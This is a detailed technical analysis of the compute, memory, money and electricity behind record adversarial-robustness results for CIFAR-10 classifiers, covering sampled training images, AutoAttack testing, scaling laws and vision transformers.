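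It is unclear whether larger batches also make the network more robust. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with 5 million generated images and got 63.90% with a batch of 128, 65.21% with 512 and 65.50% with 2,048. Elsewhere in the same paper, what appears to be the same setting with a batch of 512 gives 64.05% or 64.25%, depending on the share of original images. That is about a point lower, and the whole gain from the smallest batch to the largest was only 1.6 points. With 20 million generated images and 400 epochs, the larger batch did slightly worse, reaching 63.84% with 2,048 and 64.16% with 512, though the mix of original and generated images again differed slightly.

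The hyperparameter search that Bartoldson and colleagues ran before their main experiments provides better support. They chose a batch size of 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger ones. The preference for large batches seems to depend on having plenty of data, because Wang's team cites earlier work that found 128 was best when training on CIFAR-10 alone.

### What has to fit in memory

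A processor can only work on what fits in its memory. *Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (Sohoni, Aberger and colleagues, 2019) measured what fills that memory when a wide residual network trains on CIFAR-10. The weights take up the least. The gradients and the momentum (a running average of past gradients that smooths the updates) together take up twice as much. By far the largest share goes to activations, the intermediate results of every layer, which the program has to keep until the backward pass has used them.

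The record recipes add one more item, weight averaging. After each update, the program moves a second copy of the weights slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.995\,\bar\theta + 0.005\,\theta.$$

The averaged copy of the weights becomes the finished classifier. In the 2020 DeepMind study, without added images, averaging helped about as much as switching to TRADES, which added 1.1 points. Averaging doubles the memory needed for the weights, but these are the smallest item in memory, so Debenedetti and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that it doubles the memory requirement.

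A rough estimate for WRN-70-16 shows the proportions. Wang's team used A100s with 40 gigabytes for its smaller network, and the estimate assumes the same model here:

- Weights, gradients, momentum and averaged weights: 4 × 267 million numbers × 4 bytes = 4.3 GB.
- Activations for one image: the convolutional layers produce about 10 million numbers. The program stores roughly three for each of them, because the normalisation, the activation function and the next convolution all keep their own inputs. At 4 bytes each, this makes about 120 MB.
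- Activations for the batch: 1,024 images over eight processors is 128 each, and TRADES needs the clean and the attacked version of every image at the same time. 256 × 120 MB = 31 GB.

The total is about 35 GB out of 40 GB. The same calculation for WRN-28-10, with a batch of 2,048 on four processors, gives just under 30 GB. So Wang and colleagues probably used about the largest batches that would fit, which is consistent with their remark that they chose batch sizes based on network size and the number of processors.

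The smooth activation functions in these recipes increase memory use. The backward pass through ReLU, an older function, needs only ReLU's output, which is already stored for the next convolution, so the program keeps two numbers instead of three. Debenedetti and colleagues put the memory needed with GELU, a smooth function, at about 1.5 times that needed with ReLU, which matches this three-to-two ratio.

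A group with fewer processors can still use a large batch if it accepts a slower run. Sohoni and colleagues describe microbatching, which processes the batch in small portions and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. This takes no extra arithmetic, but it changes batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages over the images processed together. In their tests with ordinary training, portions as small as ten images did no harm.

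Another method, gradient checkpointing (which has nothing to do with saved weights), stores only some activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In ordinary training, it cut activation memory by a factor of 5.8 for about 30% more arithmetic. In adversarial training, the extra arithmetic depends on where the method is used. Memory use peaks at the TRADES loss, and recomputing activations only there would add about two passes to the 27, or 7%. But each PGD step also stores activations for one version of every image, and these would then determine the peak. Recomputing them as well would add ten more passes, bringing the extra arithmetic to 44%.

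## What does a whole record cost, from sampling to the final test?

The 2023 record took about 3,085 A100-hours: 437 to sample 50 million images and 2,648 to train the classifier on them. A single A100 would have taken more than four months. The table compares that run with six others. All the A100-hours are estimates, most of them based on timings that Wang and colleagues published. Those timings work out to 8.74 A100-hours per million images, 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100s for WRN-28-10, and 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100s for WRN-70-16.

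| Run | Sampling | Training | Total | Sampling's share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, best 1 million of 5 million images, 400 epochs | 5 × 8.74 = 44 | 400 × 3.45 min × 4 = 92 | 136 | 32% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million images, 2,400 epochs | 20 × 8.74 = 175 | 2,400 × 3.45 min × 4 = 552 | 727 | 24% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10, 50 million images, 1,600 epochs | 50 × 8.74 = 437 | 1,600 × 3.45 min × 4 = 368 | 805 | 54% | 67.17% |
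| WRN-70-16, 5 million images, 800 epochs | 5 × 8.74 = 44 | 800 × 9.93 min × 8 = 1,059 | 1,103 | 4% | 67.92% |
| 2023 record: WRN-70-16, 50 million images, 2,000 epochs | 50 × 8.74 = 437 | 2,000 × 9.93 min × 8 = 2,648 | 3,085 | 14% | 70.69% |
| 2021 record: WRN-70-16, 100 million DDPM images, 2,000 epochs | 740 to 7,400 | 2,648 | 3,400 to 10,000 | 22% to 74% | 66.11% |
| 2024 record: WRN-94-16, about 300 million images, about 10,000 epochs | 2,500 | 1.43 × 12,700 ≈ 18,000 | 20,500 | 12% | 73.71% |

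The last two rows need extra assumptions. The 2021 team trained on TPUs but used the same network and the same number of epochs and attack steps as the 2023 team, so the table lists the same training cost for both. The 2021 team's sampling cost is a range because the number of passes per image is unknown, and the table assumes between 100 and 1,000.

For the 2024 record, Bartoldson and colleagues report training compute in operations instead of hours. The 2023 training run performed 2.09 × 10²⁰ operations in 2,648 A100-hours. At the same speed per processor, the 2024 run's 1.43 × 10²¹ operations would take about 18,000 A100-hours. The 2023 program reached only 14% of the chip's rated speed, so the 2024 program could have been faster. If it was twice as fast, training took about 9,000 A100-hours, and sampling's share of the total rises from 12% to 22%.

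The rows with five million images have a smaller uncertainty. Those runs used batches of 512, but the published timings are for larger batches, so the true training times may be somewhat longer.

### Is sampling negligible?

Debenedetti and colleagues left sampling and generator training out of their operation counts. They argued that anyone can download a trained generator, that sampling is "negligible compared to the overall training compute", and that many training runs can share one pool. But sampling is not negligible for a small network trained once on a large pool. It took more than half of the 805 A100-hours in the table's third row.

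It helps to express the price of a generated image in image presentations. A million presentations cost 4.6 A100-hours with WRN-28-10 and 26.5 with WRN-70-16. Sampling one EDM image therefore costs as much as 1.9 presentations to the small network, or a third of a presentation to the large one. With $r$ for this price and $k$ for the number of training runs that share the pool,

$$\frac{\text{sampling cost per run}}{\text{training cost per run}} = \frac{r}{k} \times \frac{\text{images generated}}{\text{images presented per run}}.$$

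For the 2023 record, $r$ is 0.33, $k$ is 1 and the last fraction is one half, so sampling took about a sixth as much compute as training. If four such runs shared one pool of generated images, sampling would fall to 4% of the total. With WRN-28-10 and 1,600 epochs, it would take 23 runs sharing the pool to bring sampling below 5%.

Wang and colleagues trained five classifiers with 50 million generated CIFAR-10 images. Two were the networks in the table. Two more had the same designs but were trained against attacks limited by the overall size of the change to an image, rather than by the change to each pixel value. The fifth was trained briefly for the comparison of pool sizes. If all five used the same stored images, sampling made up about 7% of the combined cost.

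Sharing images doesn't help when the images themselves are being tested. To compare different numbers of sampling steps, the same team made 16 separate pools, half with a generator that takes the class as an input and half with one that doesn't. The published timings, each for five million images, add up to 785 A100-hours, well above the time needed for the 50-million-image pool. Training one WRN-28-10 on each pool took about 1,470 more A100-hours, so sampling accounted for 35% of the experiment's compute. Any group that wants to know whether a new generator helps also has to generate new images.

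The claim is harder to defend for an older generator. With DDPM at 1,000 passes per image, $r$ rises to about 2.8 for WRN-70-16 and 16 for WRN-28-10. Sampling can then take more compute than training even for the largest networks of 2021, as the upper end of the 2021 row shows.

Debenedetti's own study used one million DDPM images released by Gowal and colleagues. Sampling them at 1,000 passes would take roughly 74 A100-hours. Timings in *DPM-Solver* (2022), a paper on faster sampling, imply a higher figure. There, 100 passes for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images took 9.67 seconds, so a million images at 1,000 passes would take 210 hours on one GPU. Training a WRN-28-10 with ten attack steps for 100 epochs, the shorter of the study's two schedules, takes about 23 A100-hours. Generating the images would therefore have taken at least three times as much GPU time as one such training run.

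But Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks, which took more than ten thousand GPU-hours. Even 210 hours of sampling is only 2% of that total. Leaving sampling out was therefore reasonable for their study, but it would not be for a group that plans one or two runs.

The study behind the 2024 record is the most favorable case for sharing generated images between training runs. Bartoldson and colleagues reused 490 million stored images across 238 runs. Sampling took about 3,100 A100-hours by the estimate given earlier, and training took about 127,000, so sampling accounted for 2.4% of the combined GPU time.

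These totals assume that a pretrained generator is available. A group with a new dataset would first need about 384 V100-hours to train an EDM model, which could roughly double the lowest total in the table.

### The final test

Training a network with the record recipes takes longer than testing it with AutoAttack, although Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that AutoAttack's runtime often exceeds training time.

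The *RobustBench* paper includes a measured time of 11.8 hours on one V100 for a WRN-28-10 with 62.82% robust accuracy. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so a more robust network takes longer to test. The figure can be scaled to the 2023 record network, which needs 7.4 times as much arithmetic per pass and withstands attack on more images:

$$11.8 \times 7.4 \times \frac{70.69}{62.82} \approx 98 \text{ V100-hours}.$$

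Counting passes gives a similar estimate. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that AutoAttack makes 29.84 forward and 7.42 backward passes on a WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-100, presumably in millions for the whole test set. That network withstood attack on 36.88% of the images. Scaling the total in proportion for a network that withstands attack on 70.69% gives about 71 million passes, or 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed of the 2023 training run, this would take about 70 A100-hours, less than 3% of the GPU time used for training.

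Even a small adversarial training run usually takes more compute than testing the resulting model. The WRN-28-10 that Gupta and colleagues trained for 155 epochs without generated images took 29 V100-hours, two and a half times as long as AutoAttack on a network of that size. Xie's statement can be true only for faster training methods or shorter runs.

Each network needs only one test, because repeating the test barely changes the result. *RobustBench* reports a standard deviation of 0.016 points across four runs of AutoAttack on that WRN-28-10.

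Testing takes a lot of compute when a group has hundreds of networks. If Debenedetti and colleagues ran the full attack on all 320 of theirs, it took at least 3,000 V100-hours, assuming that every network was as small as WRN-28-10 and about 50% robust. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the runs behind their scaling laws with a single attack of 40 PGD steps. This attack needs about 90 times fewer passes than AutoAttack on a record network and gives accuracies about one point higher.

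Newer attacks are faster than AutoAttack and slightly stronger. Xie and colleagues combined two attacks that together take a quarter of AutoAttack's time. On the 2023 record network, their combination lowered robust accuracy from 70.70% to 70.61%. The attack in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) ran 3.87 times as fast as AutoAttack on the CIFAR-100 version of the same network and lowered robust accuracy to 42.66%, compared with 42.67% for AutoAttack. A group that wants a place on the leaderboard still has to run AutoAttack.

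Some groups run a smaller test instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cites limited computing resources for attacking only a quarter of the test images and leaving out FAB. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. Comparisons within the paper are still fair because every network was tested the same way, but that difference is larger than the 0.38 points between the 2023 record and the modified WRN-70-16 that followed it.

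A less visible part of the evaluation takes place during training. After every epoch, Wang and colleagues attacked 1,024 held-out images with 40 PGD steps to find the best version of the network:

- Checking: 1,024 images × 40 steps × 2 passes = 82,000 passes per epoch.
- Training: 50,000 images × 27 passes = 1.35 million passes per epoch.

The checks add 6% to the computation, or about 160 A100-hours over the whole record run, which is more than twice what the final AutoAttack evaluation takes. It is unclear whether the published time per epoch already includes them. The checks also brought little benefit in six runs with 20 million generated images. The version chosen this way never beat the last one by more than 0.05 points under AutoAttack, and in one run it was 0.29 points worse.

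### The search costs more than the final run

For both the 2023 and the 2024 record, the experiments around the final run cost several times as much as the run itself.

The comparisons that Wang and colleagues report for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 allow a rough count. They cover training length, pool size, sampling steps, batch size, $\beta$, image augmentation, the mixing ratio and a few other settings. Without double-counting the default setting, they come to about 66 training runs:

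- Total length: about 36,000 epochs.
- Cost: 36,000 × 3.45 min × 4 = about 8,300 A100-hours (estimate).

That is three times the training cost of the record, even though all these runs used the small network. The count excludes any unpublished runs and one set of mixing-ratio experiments shown only as a graph. Some of the 66 runs were probably done to explain the result afterward, not to search for it.

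The team also trained record-size networks for 2,000 epochs on two other problems, CIFAR-100 and the attacker with the overall limit. Those two runs took another 5,300 A100-hours.

For the 2024 record the accounts are more complete. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, trained eight networks on a grid of datasets to fit their scaling laws. Four generator settings supplied datasets of 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images, and three other settings supplied only 5, 10 and 30 million. Because training cost is proportional to network size times images shown, the whole grid can be added up at once:

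- Weights in the eight networks together: 971 million.
- Images shown to each network across all datasets: 4 × 215 million + 3 × 45 million = 995 million.
- Operations: 7,822 × 971 million × 995 million = 7.6 × 10²¹ (estimate).

The grid's 232 runs took 5.3 times as much compute as the record run. One further run with 300 million images and the five final models bring the total to the 238 runs that the team reports. Together, these took more than 10²² operations, of which the record run accounts for at most 14%. The 238 runs don't seem to include the preliminary runs to choose batch sizes and learning rates, since the runs above already add up to that number.

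The Livermore team ran its grid to predict how robustness grows with compute, not just to search for a record. But it used those predictions to choose the sizes of its final models, so the grid's cost is part of the cost of the result. How much later groups can save by using the same predictions is a separate question.

The published information gives only a lower limit on the compute used for the 2021 record. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks per setting, which would bring the record's training time to about 5,300 A100-hours at the 2023 speed. The two networks differed by an average of 0.12 points of robust accuracy, so picking the better one gains about 0.06 points over picking at random, and only if the held-out images always identify it correctly. The team also trained ten copies of a WRN-28-10 without generated images to measure how much results vary by chance.

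Larger networks soon take too much compute to train repeatedly. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to report a standard deviation for every experiment. They repeated only the standard recipe that needed the least compute, and its five runs took about 460 A100-hours. Five runs of the record recipe would have taken more than 13,000 A100-hours, so the 70.69% comes from one trained network.

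A group that only copies a published recipe skips the search. To reproduce the 2023 record, it would need about 3,085 A100-hours plus the final test, if the first attempt works.

### Money and electricity

Rental prices for an A100 vary with the provider and the contract. The table below uses an illustrative rate of $2 per hour, not a quoted price. The rent is proportional to this rate, so at $1 per hour it would halve.

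The electricity cost estimates here follow the method of Debenedetti and colleagues. They multiplied the graphics processors' power draw by the training time, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, and charged $0.12 per kilowatt-hour, the average US rate at the time. They measured the power draw, whereas these estimates assume 400 watts, the rated maximum of the A100 model that Wang's team used. One A100-hour then uses 0.63 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 7.6 cents.

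| Work | A100-hours | Rent at $2 per hour | Electricity | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million selected images, 400 epochs | 136 | $270 | 86 kWh | $10 |
| WRN-28-10, 50 million images, 1,600 epochs | 805 | $1,600 | 510 kWh | $61 |
| 2023 record, sampling and training | 3,085 | $6,200 | 1,950 kWh | $234 |
| 2024 record, sampling and training | 20,500 | $41,000 | 13,000 kWh | $1,600 |
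| All 238 Livermore runs and their images | 130,000 | $260,000 | 82,000 kWh | $9,900 |

Electricity comes to about 4% of the price of renting the processors, so a group pays mainly for access to them. A university that already owns eight A100s could run the 2023 recipe for a few hundred dollars of electricity, but the run would occupy all eight for about 16 days.

The overhead factor of 1.58 was the global average for data centres in 2018, and a modern facility may have less overhead. But the method counts only the graphics processors, not the rest of each machine, which pushes the estimates down. The figures for the Livermore runs are even less certain, because they come from converting operations into hours on a chip that the team may not have used.

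Debenedetti and colleagues also estimated carbon emissions from electricity use, at a rate of 566 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour for a US data centre. At that rate, the 2023 record would have emitted about 1.1 tonnes of CO₂ and the full Livermore study about 47 tonnes.

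## How much of the spending was necessary?

The 2023 record took about 3,085 A100-hours, for a network of 267 million weights, 100 million image presentations and a pool of 50 million generated images. A network half the size can train on twice as many images with the same training compute, and it might end up more robust.

Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much of the spending was necessary without trying every combination. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the result of a run from its size. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first scaling laws for CIFAR-10 robustness that account for the quality of the generated images.

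### A formula for the loss

The eight networks in the team's grid had between 6 million and 316 million weights. The seven generator settings were EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 steps, plus PFGM++ and DG. With rare exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once, so $D$ can stand for both the number of distinct images and the number of image presentations.

With $N$ for the number of weights, the formula is

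$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}.$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images after an attack of 40 PGD steps. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E'$ is a floor that remains however large both become. The fit gave $A = 6.69$ and $\alpha = 0.24$ for the network term, $B = 9.89$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $\zeta = -0.28$ for the data term, and $E = 0.48$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$ for the floor. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the constant in the TRADES loss.)

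The team fitted five of the constants to 40 runs on DG images, then fitted the two quality constants, $\zeta$ and $\epsilon$, to runs on three EDM settings. The formula predicted losses well for the PFGM++ and six-step EDM runs, which the team had kept out of the fit.

The 20-step sampling was worth its cost, because image quality mainly changes the floor, the loss that extra training cannot get below. The floor is 0.57 for EDM images made in 20 steps and 0.67 for those made in seven. Near these values, lowering the loss by 0.01 adds about 0.75 points of robust accuracy, so using the seven-step images lowers accuracy by about seven points that no amount of extra training can recover.

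For the 2023 record, the constants give

$$0.064 + 0.107 + 0.567 = 0.737,$$

after rounding. The floor makes up three quarters of the loss. Only the other two terms respond to spending, and the data term is much the larger of them.

That imbalance is a sign of wasted compute. Training compute is proportional to network size times the number of images, $N \times D$, so at a fixed budget a 1% larger network means 1% fewer images. This lowers the first term by 0.24% and raises the second by 0.23%. At the best setting the two changes cancel, and because these percentages are nearly equal, the two terms must be nearly equal too. The 2023 network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

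Solving for the best setting gives

$$N^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.49}, \qquad D^* \propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.51}.$$

If the budget grows tenfold, the network size and the number of images should therefore each grow about threefold. For the 2023 budget, the rounded constants give about 93 million weights and 290 million images. The team chose 79 million weights.

### Predictions and results

The team trained five more networks, with sizes taken from its predictions. The table shows four of them next to the 2023 record. The pairings of networks with datasets are partly inferred, because Bartoldson and colleagues list the networks and the dataset sizes separately, but the compute budgets they report fit only these pairs. The predicted accuracies are estimates calculated from the published constants and the team's formula for converting loss $L$ to accuracy, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$.

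| Network | Weights | Image presentations | Training compute (2023 record = 1) | Predicted, 40 PGD steps | Measured, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 record | 267 million | 100 million | 1 | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| WRN-58-12 | 122 million | 175 million | 0.8 | 70.6% | about the same as 2023 |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 1.03 | 71.0% | 71.59% |
| WRN-82-16, no real images | 316 million | 300 million | 3.6 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
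| WRN-94-16, 2024 record | 366 million | 500 million | 6.9 | 73.5% | 73.71% |

The claim that the 2023 record could have been reached with 20% less training compute is based on the WRN-58-12 run. WRN-82-8 used as much training compute as the 2023 record and scored 0.9 points higher with less than a third of the weights. The paper's abstract lists savings of 20% in compute for training and 70% for running the finished classifier, but the two savings seem to belong to different networks, since WRN-82-8 took 70% less compute to run but no less to train.

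The formula predicts a gain of 3.0 points from the 2023 record to the 2024 one, which matches the measured gain, even though these runs were far outside the range it was fitted to. The absolute values it predicts are less certain, because rounding in the constants could shift them all by a point or so.

After the one-point correction for the weaker 40-step attack, the network trained without real images scores almost exactly as predicted, and the networks that also saw original CIFAR-10 photographs score 1.2 to 1.6 points above their predictions. The runs used to fit the formula contained no real images, so the photographs may explain the surplus. If so, they save a lot of compute, since the formula predicts that one extra point takes roughly twice as much. But in a test on another kind of network, described below, leaving out the real images lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

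WRN-82-8 is an awkward success for the formula because it falls in a region the team excluded from the fit. They left out all runs that combined fewer than 100 million weights, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10, because the smallest networks did worse there than predicted. However, including those runs barely changes the constants, and WRN-82-8 did better than predicted.

A group that will use its classifier heavily can train an even smaller network. The team calculates that a network half the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 10% more training compute. The published constants give about 14%, which is still a small increase.

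### The saving moves to the sampling bill

The compute figures in these comparisons cover only training. Bartoldson and colleagues did not count the operations used to generate the images. This omission made little difference for them because they had already stored hundreds of millions of images for their 232 grid runs, but it matters a lot for a group that starts without stored images.

At equal training compute, WRN-82-8 needs 267 ÷ 79 × 100 million = 338 million presentations. The actual run used 300 million distinct images, six times the 2023 pool. The table also includes sampling, calculated with the A100-hour rates used earlier.

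| Run | Distinct generated images | Sampling | Training | Total A100-hours (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 record | 50 million | 437 | 2,648 | 3,085 |
| WRN-58-12 | 150 million | 1,270 | 2,120 | 3,390 |
| WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 2,500 | 2,730 | 5,230 |

The 20% saving disappears once sampling is included. WRN-58-12 needs about 530 fewer A100-hours for training but about 830 more for sampling, so its total is 10% higher than that of the record it matched. WRN-82-8 uses 70% more compute in total than the 2023 record.

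The formula can also be solved again with sampling included. Suppose a run has to pay for every generated image and uses it once:

- Training: 2,648 ÷ (100 × 267) = 0.099 A100-hours per million presentations for each million weights.
- Sampling: 8.74 A100-hours per million images, or as much as training costs for another 8.74 ÷ 0.099 = 88 million weights.
- Total cost: proportional to $D \times (N + 88\text{ million})$.

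In this calculation, sampling the images adds as much compute as 88 million extra weights that don't improve the classifier. This overhead is proportionally larger for a small network, so the best network size goes up. For a total of 3,085 A100-hours, the optimum is about 190 million weights and 112 million images, with a predicted accuracy of 70.4%, compared with 70.5% for the 2023 recipe. By this estimate, a group making one run from scratch would have gained nothing by following the scaling law. If four runs share the generated images, the overhead per run falls to the equivalent of 22 million weights, and smaller networks look better again.

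All this assumes that the images have to be fresh. If WRN-82-8 could reach 71.59% by going through the 2023 pool of 50 million about six times, its total would fall to roughly 3,200 A100-hours, and most of the promised improvement would be real. None of the Livermore runs tests this. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network for 10,000 epochs on the same 50 million images, which Wang and colleagues had generated. They used each image about eight times, and the network was far better at the end than after 2,000 epochs. The experiment has no comparison run with fresh images, so it shows that reuse works but not how much it reduces accuracy.

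### A flatter law from a fixed pool

Debenedetti and colleagues came to a gloomier view of compute. They sorted their 320 networks into 19 groups by training FLOPs, took the best robust accuracy in each and fitted a power law:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.02$, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%, for example. The exponent is rounded to one significant digit, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.035. The fit is also loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.76.

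Both the 2023 and 2024 records lie far above this curve. The best network in the study reached 60.14%. The study's largest training setting, WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs, took a fifth of the training compute of the 2023 record. The power law predicts about 61% at five times the compute of that setting, but the 2023 record was 70.69%. The 2024 record used 34 times the compute of that setting, for which the power law predicts about 62%.

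The pool of images explains much of the gap. The networks in this study trained either on CIFAR-10 alone or with one million DDPM images added, so a 400-epoch run repeated the same images many times. The DDPM images were also of lower quality than EDM's. The team used extra compute for larger networks, more attack steps and more epochs, but added no new data. In the Livermore formula, the data term stayed high while the team spent money on the other term. Part of the gap also came from the team's training program, which fell short of the published results even at the same settings.

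The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Livermore formula predicts that a tenfold increase in compute from the 2023 budget would add about three points, multiplying robust accuracy by 1.04 instead of 1.02. The next tenfold increase would add only a little over two points. Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that robust accuracy rose faster with compute when generated images were used, and they recommended work on extra data. Both teams conclude that compute alone will not solve the problem. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore co-wrote both studies.

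*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect data to matter this much. It constructs a task in which each example has many large features and one tiny feature that reveals the label. An ordinary classifier learns the task at once from the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature with a small change. A robust classifier therefore has to use the large features. Their link to the label follows no pattern, so the classifier has to memorise the label for each combination, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

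Prach and Lampert found a much milder version of the same effect on CIFAR-10. More training data reliably improved robustness, and their networks could be robust on the training images without being robust on new ones. They used networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness and a different limit on the attack, so their numbers don't transfer to the record recipes.

Outside adversarial training, the order of importance can reverse, with model size mattering more than data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times the data lowered the success rate of their attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and ten times the model size lowered it by 13.4 points. But these attacks covered pictures with coloured masks or changed their style, with no limit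 on how much pixel values could change and no access to the network. The larger models also tended to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, two teams credit scale for their gains. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that larger networks and more data improved on the previous best by 11.4 points. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025), Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, which they attribute to synthetic data and model size. They also had to deal with an oscillating loss that led to overfitting, a problem that a smooth formula for the loss does not capture.

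### Extrapolating to human level

Bartoldson and colleagues extended their curve to their estimate of human performance, about 90%. The curve reaches that level at roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. It also flattens out at about that level, so if the curve is right, no budget would bring a network close to 100%.

Even this forecast assumes a generator that does not exist, with an FID of zero and an unlimited supply of images. For DG, the best generator in the study, the formula gives a limit of about 84%. By this formula, a wide residual network trained on today's images would never reach 90%, however much compute was used.

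The extrapolation to $10^{30}$ operations assumes four billion times the compute of the largest run in the main grid, which used $2.5 \times 10^{20}$. The team fitted three formulas to its data, and their predictions diverge long before that point. For PFGM++ images and $10^{25}$ operations, the predicted losses convert to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The 88% figure comes from a plain power law with no floor on the loss. The other two formulas include a floor, and with perfect images their predicted accuracy plateaus at 90% and 87%.

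The conversion from loss to accuracy is another weak point. It is a straight line through results with losses of about 0.73 and above, and the forecast extends it to 0.48. Small errors also matter more near the plateau. By the published constants, the last 1,000-fold increase in compute, from $10^{27}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, adds only 1.3 points, so an error of one point in the estimate of human performance changes the compute needed by a factor of a few hundred.

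The human estimate could easily be off by that much. It is based on the three in-house raters, who averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the 2024 record network. The team assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images the network got right, which brings the total to 90.46%. With GPT-4 in place of the people, the same calculation gives 85.31%.

The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of those images, probably on more than a tenth of them. If so, roughly a third of the "human error" would have occurred without an attack. However, the raters might make more mistakes under an attack aimed at people, since this one was designed to fool the network. The agreement between the plateau and the human score is suggestive, but each could change by several points.

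There is stronger evidence that the attacks changed what some images show. When the team removed the 727 images it judged invalid, the 2024 network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some of the money spent on the last few percentage points may be going into training a network to give the original label to images that no longer match it.

### Changing the network instead

A better design can, in principle, improve robustness without more images or epochs. Peng and colleagues (2023) modified the layers of WRN-70-16 and otherwise followed the 2023 recipe. RobustBench lists their network at 71.07%, a gain of 0.38 points. This small gain may be specific to the standard attack. Huang and colleagues compared the two networks under a limit on the overall size of the change, which neither was trained for, and the modified one did about a point worse.

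Switching to a vision transformer helped more. This kind of network cuts the image into small patches and learns which of them to compare with one another. Earlier attempts had done badly on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attributed to overfitting on too little data. The 50 million EDM images solved that problem. They trained two sizes, ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, both using patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The compute column below is an estimate from the published operation counts for ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16, with ViT-L/2 scaled up by its number of weights.

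| Network | Weights | Epochs | Training compute (2023 record = 1) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 1 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 0.56 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 1.7 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 2.0 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 10 | 74.97% |

ViT-B/2 beat the 2023 record with 44% less training compute and no additional images. Unlike the saving from the scaling law, this one does not require extra compute to generate images. The third and fourth rows also support the Livermore advice, since the small transformer, trained for longer, did better than the large one with less compute.

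ViT-L/2 beat the 2024 record by 1.26 points, although RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. By the estimate above, it used about one and a half times the training compute of WRN-94-16, even though, as Wu and colleagues stress, it had fewer weights and was trained on fewer, poorer images. This is because a transformer does more arithmetic per weight. The Livermore formula predicts a gain of about 0.4 points from that much extra compute, so the design would account for the remaining 0.8 or so.

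ViT-B/2 failed with the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) used for wide residual networks, so the team used a newer one called Lion. This change does not explain the result, since a WRN-28-10 reached 67.42% with Lion instead of 67.31%. The transformer also worked better with different settings, including a larger share of generated images. In 1,000-epoch runs tested with 40 PGD steps, ViT-B/2 did best with 90% generated images, reaching 73.77%, and it reached 73.56% with no real images.

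On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 reached 42.74% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, practically the same as the 42.67% of WRN-70-16. ViT-L/2 reached 44.07% after 6,000 epochs, using about six times the training compute of WRN-70-16. The 1.4-point gain in robust accuracy seems small for that much compute, but clean accuracy also rose, from 75.22% to 82.45%.

The team states its training speed, so the length of these runs can be estimated. It used a Google machine called a TPU v4-256, whose name by Google's convention counts cores, two to a chip, and batches of 1,024:

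- ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-10: 488,000 updates ÷ 3.18 per second = 43 hours, or about 5,500 chip-hours.
- ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-100: 293,000 updates ÷ 3.18 per second = 26 hours, or about 3,300 chip-hours.
- ViT-B/2 for 2,000 epochs: 98,000 updates ÷ 10.34 per second = 2.6 hours, or about 340 chip-hours.

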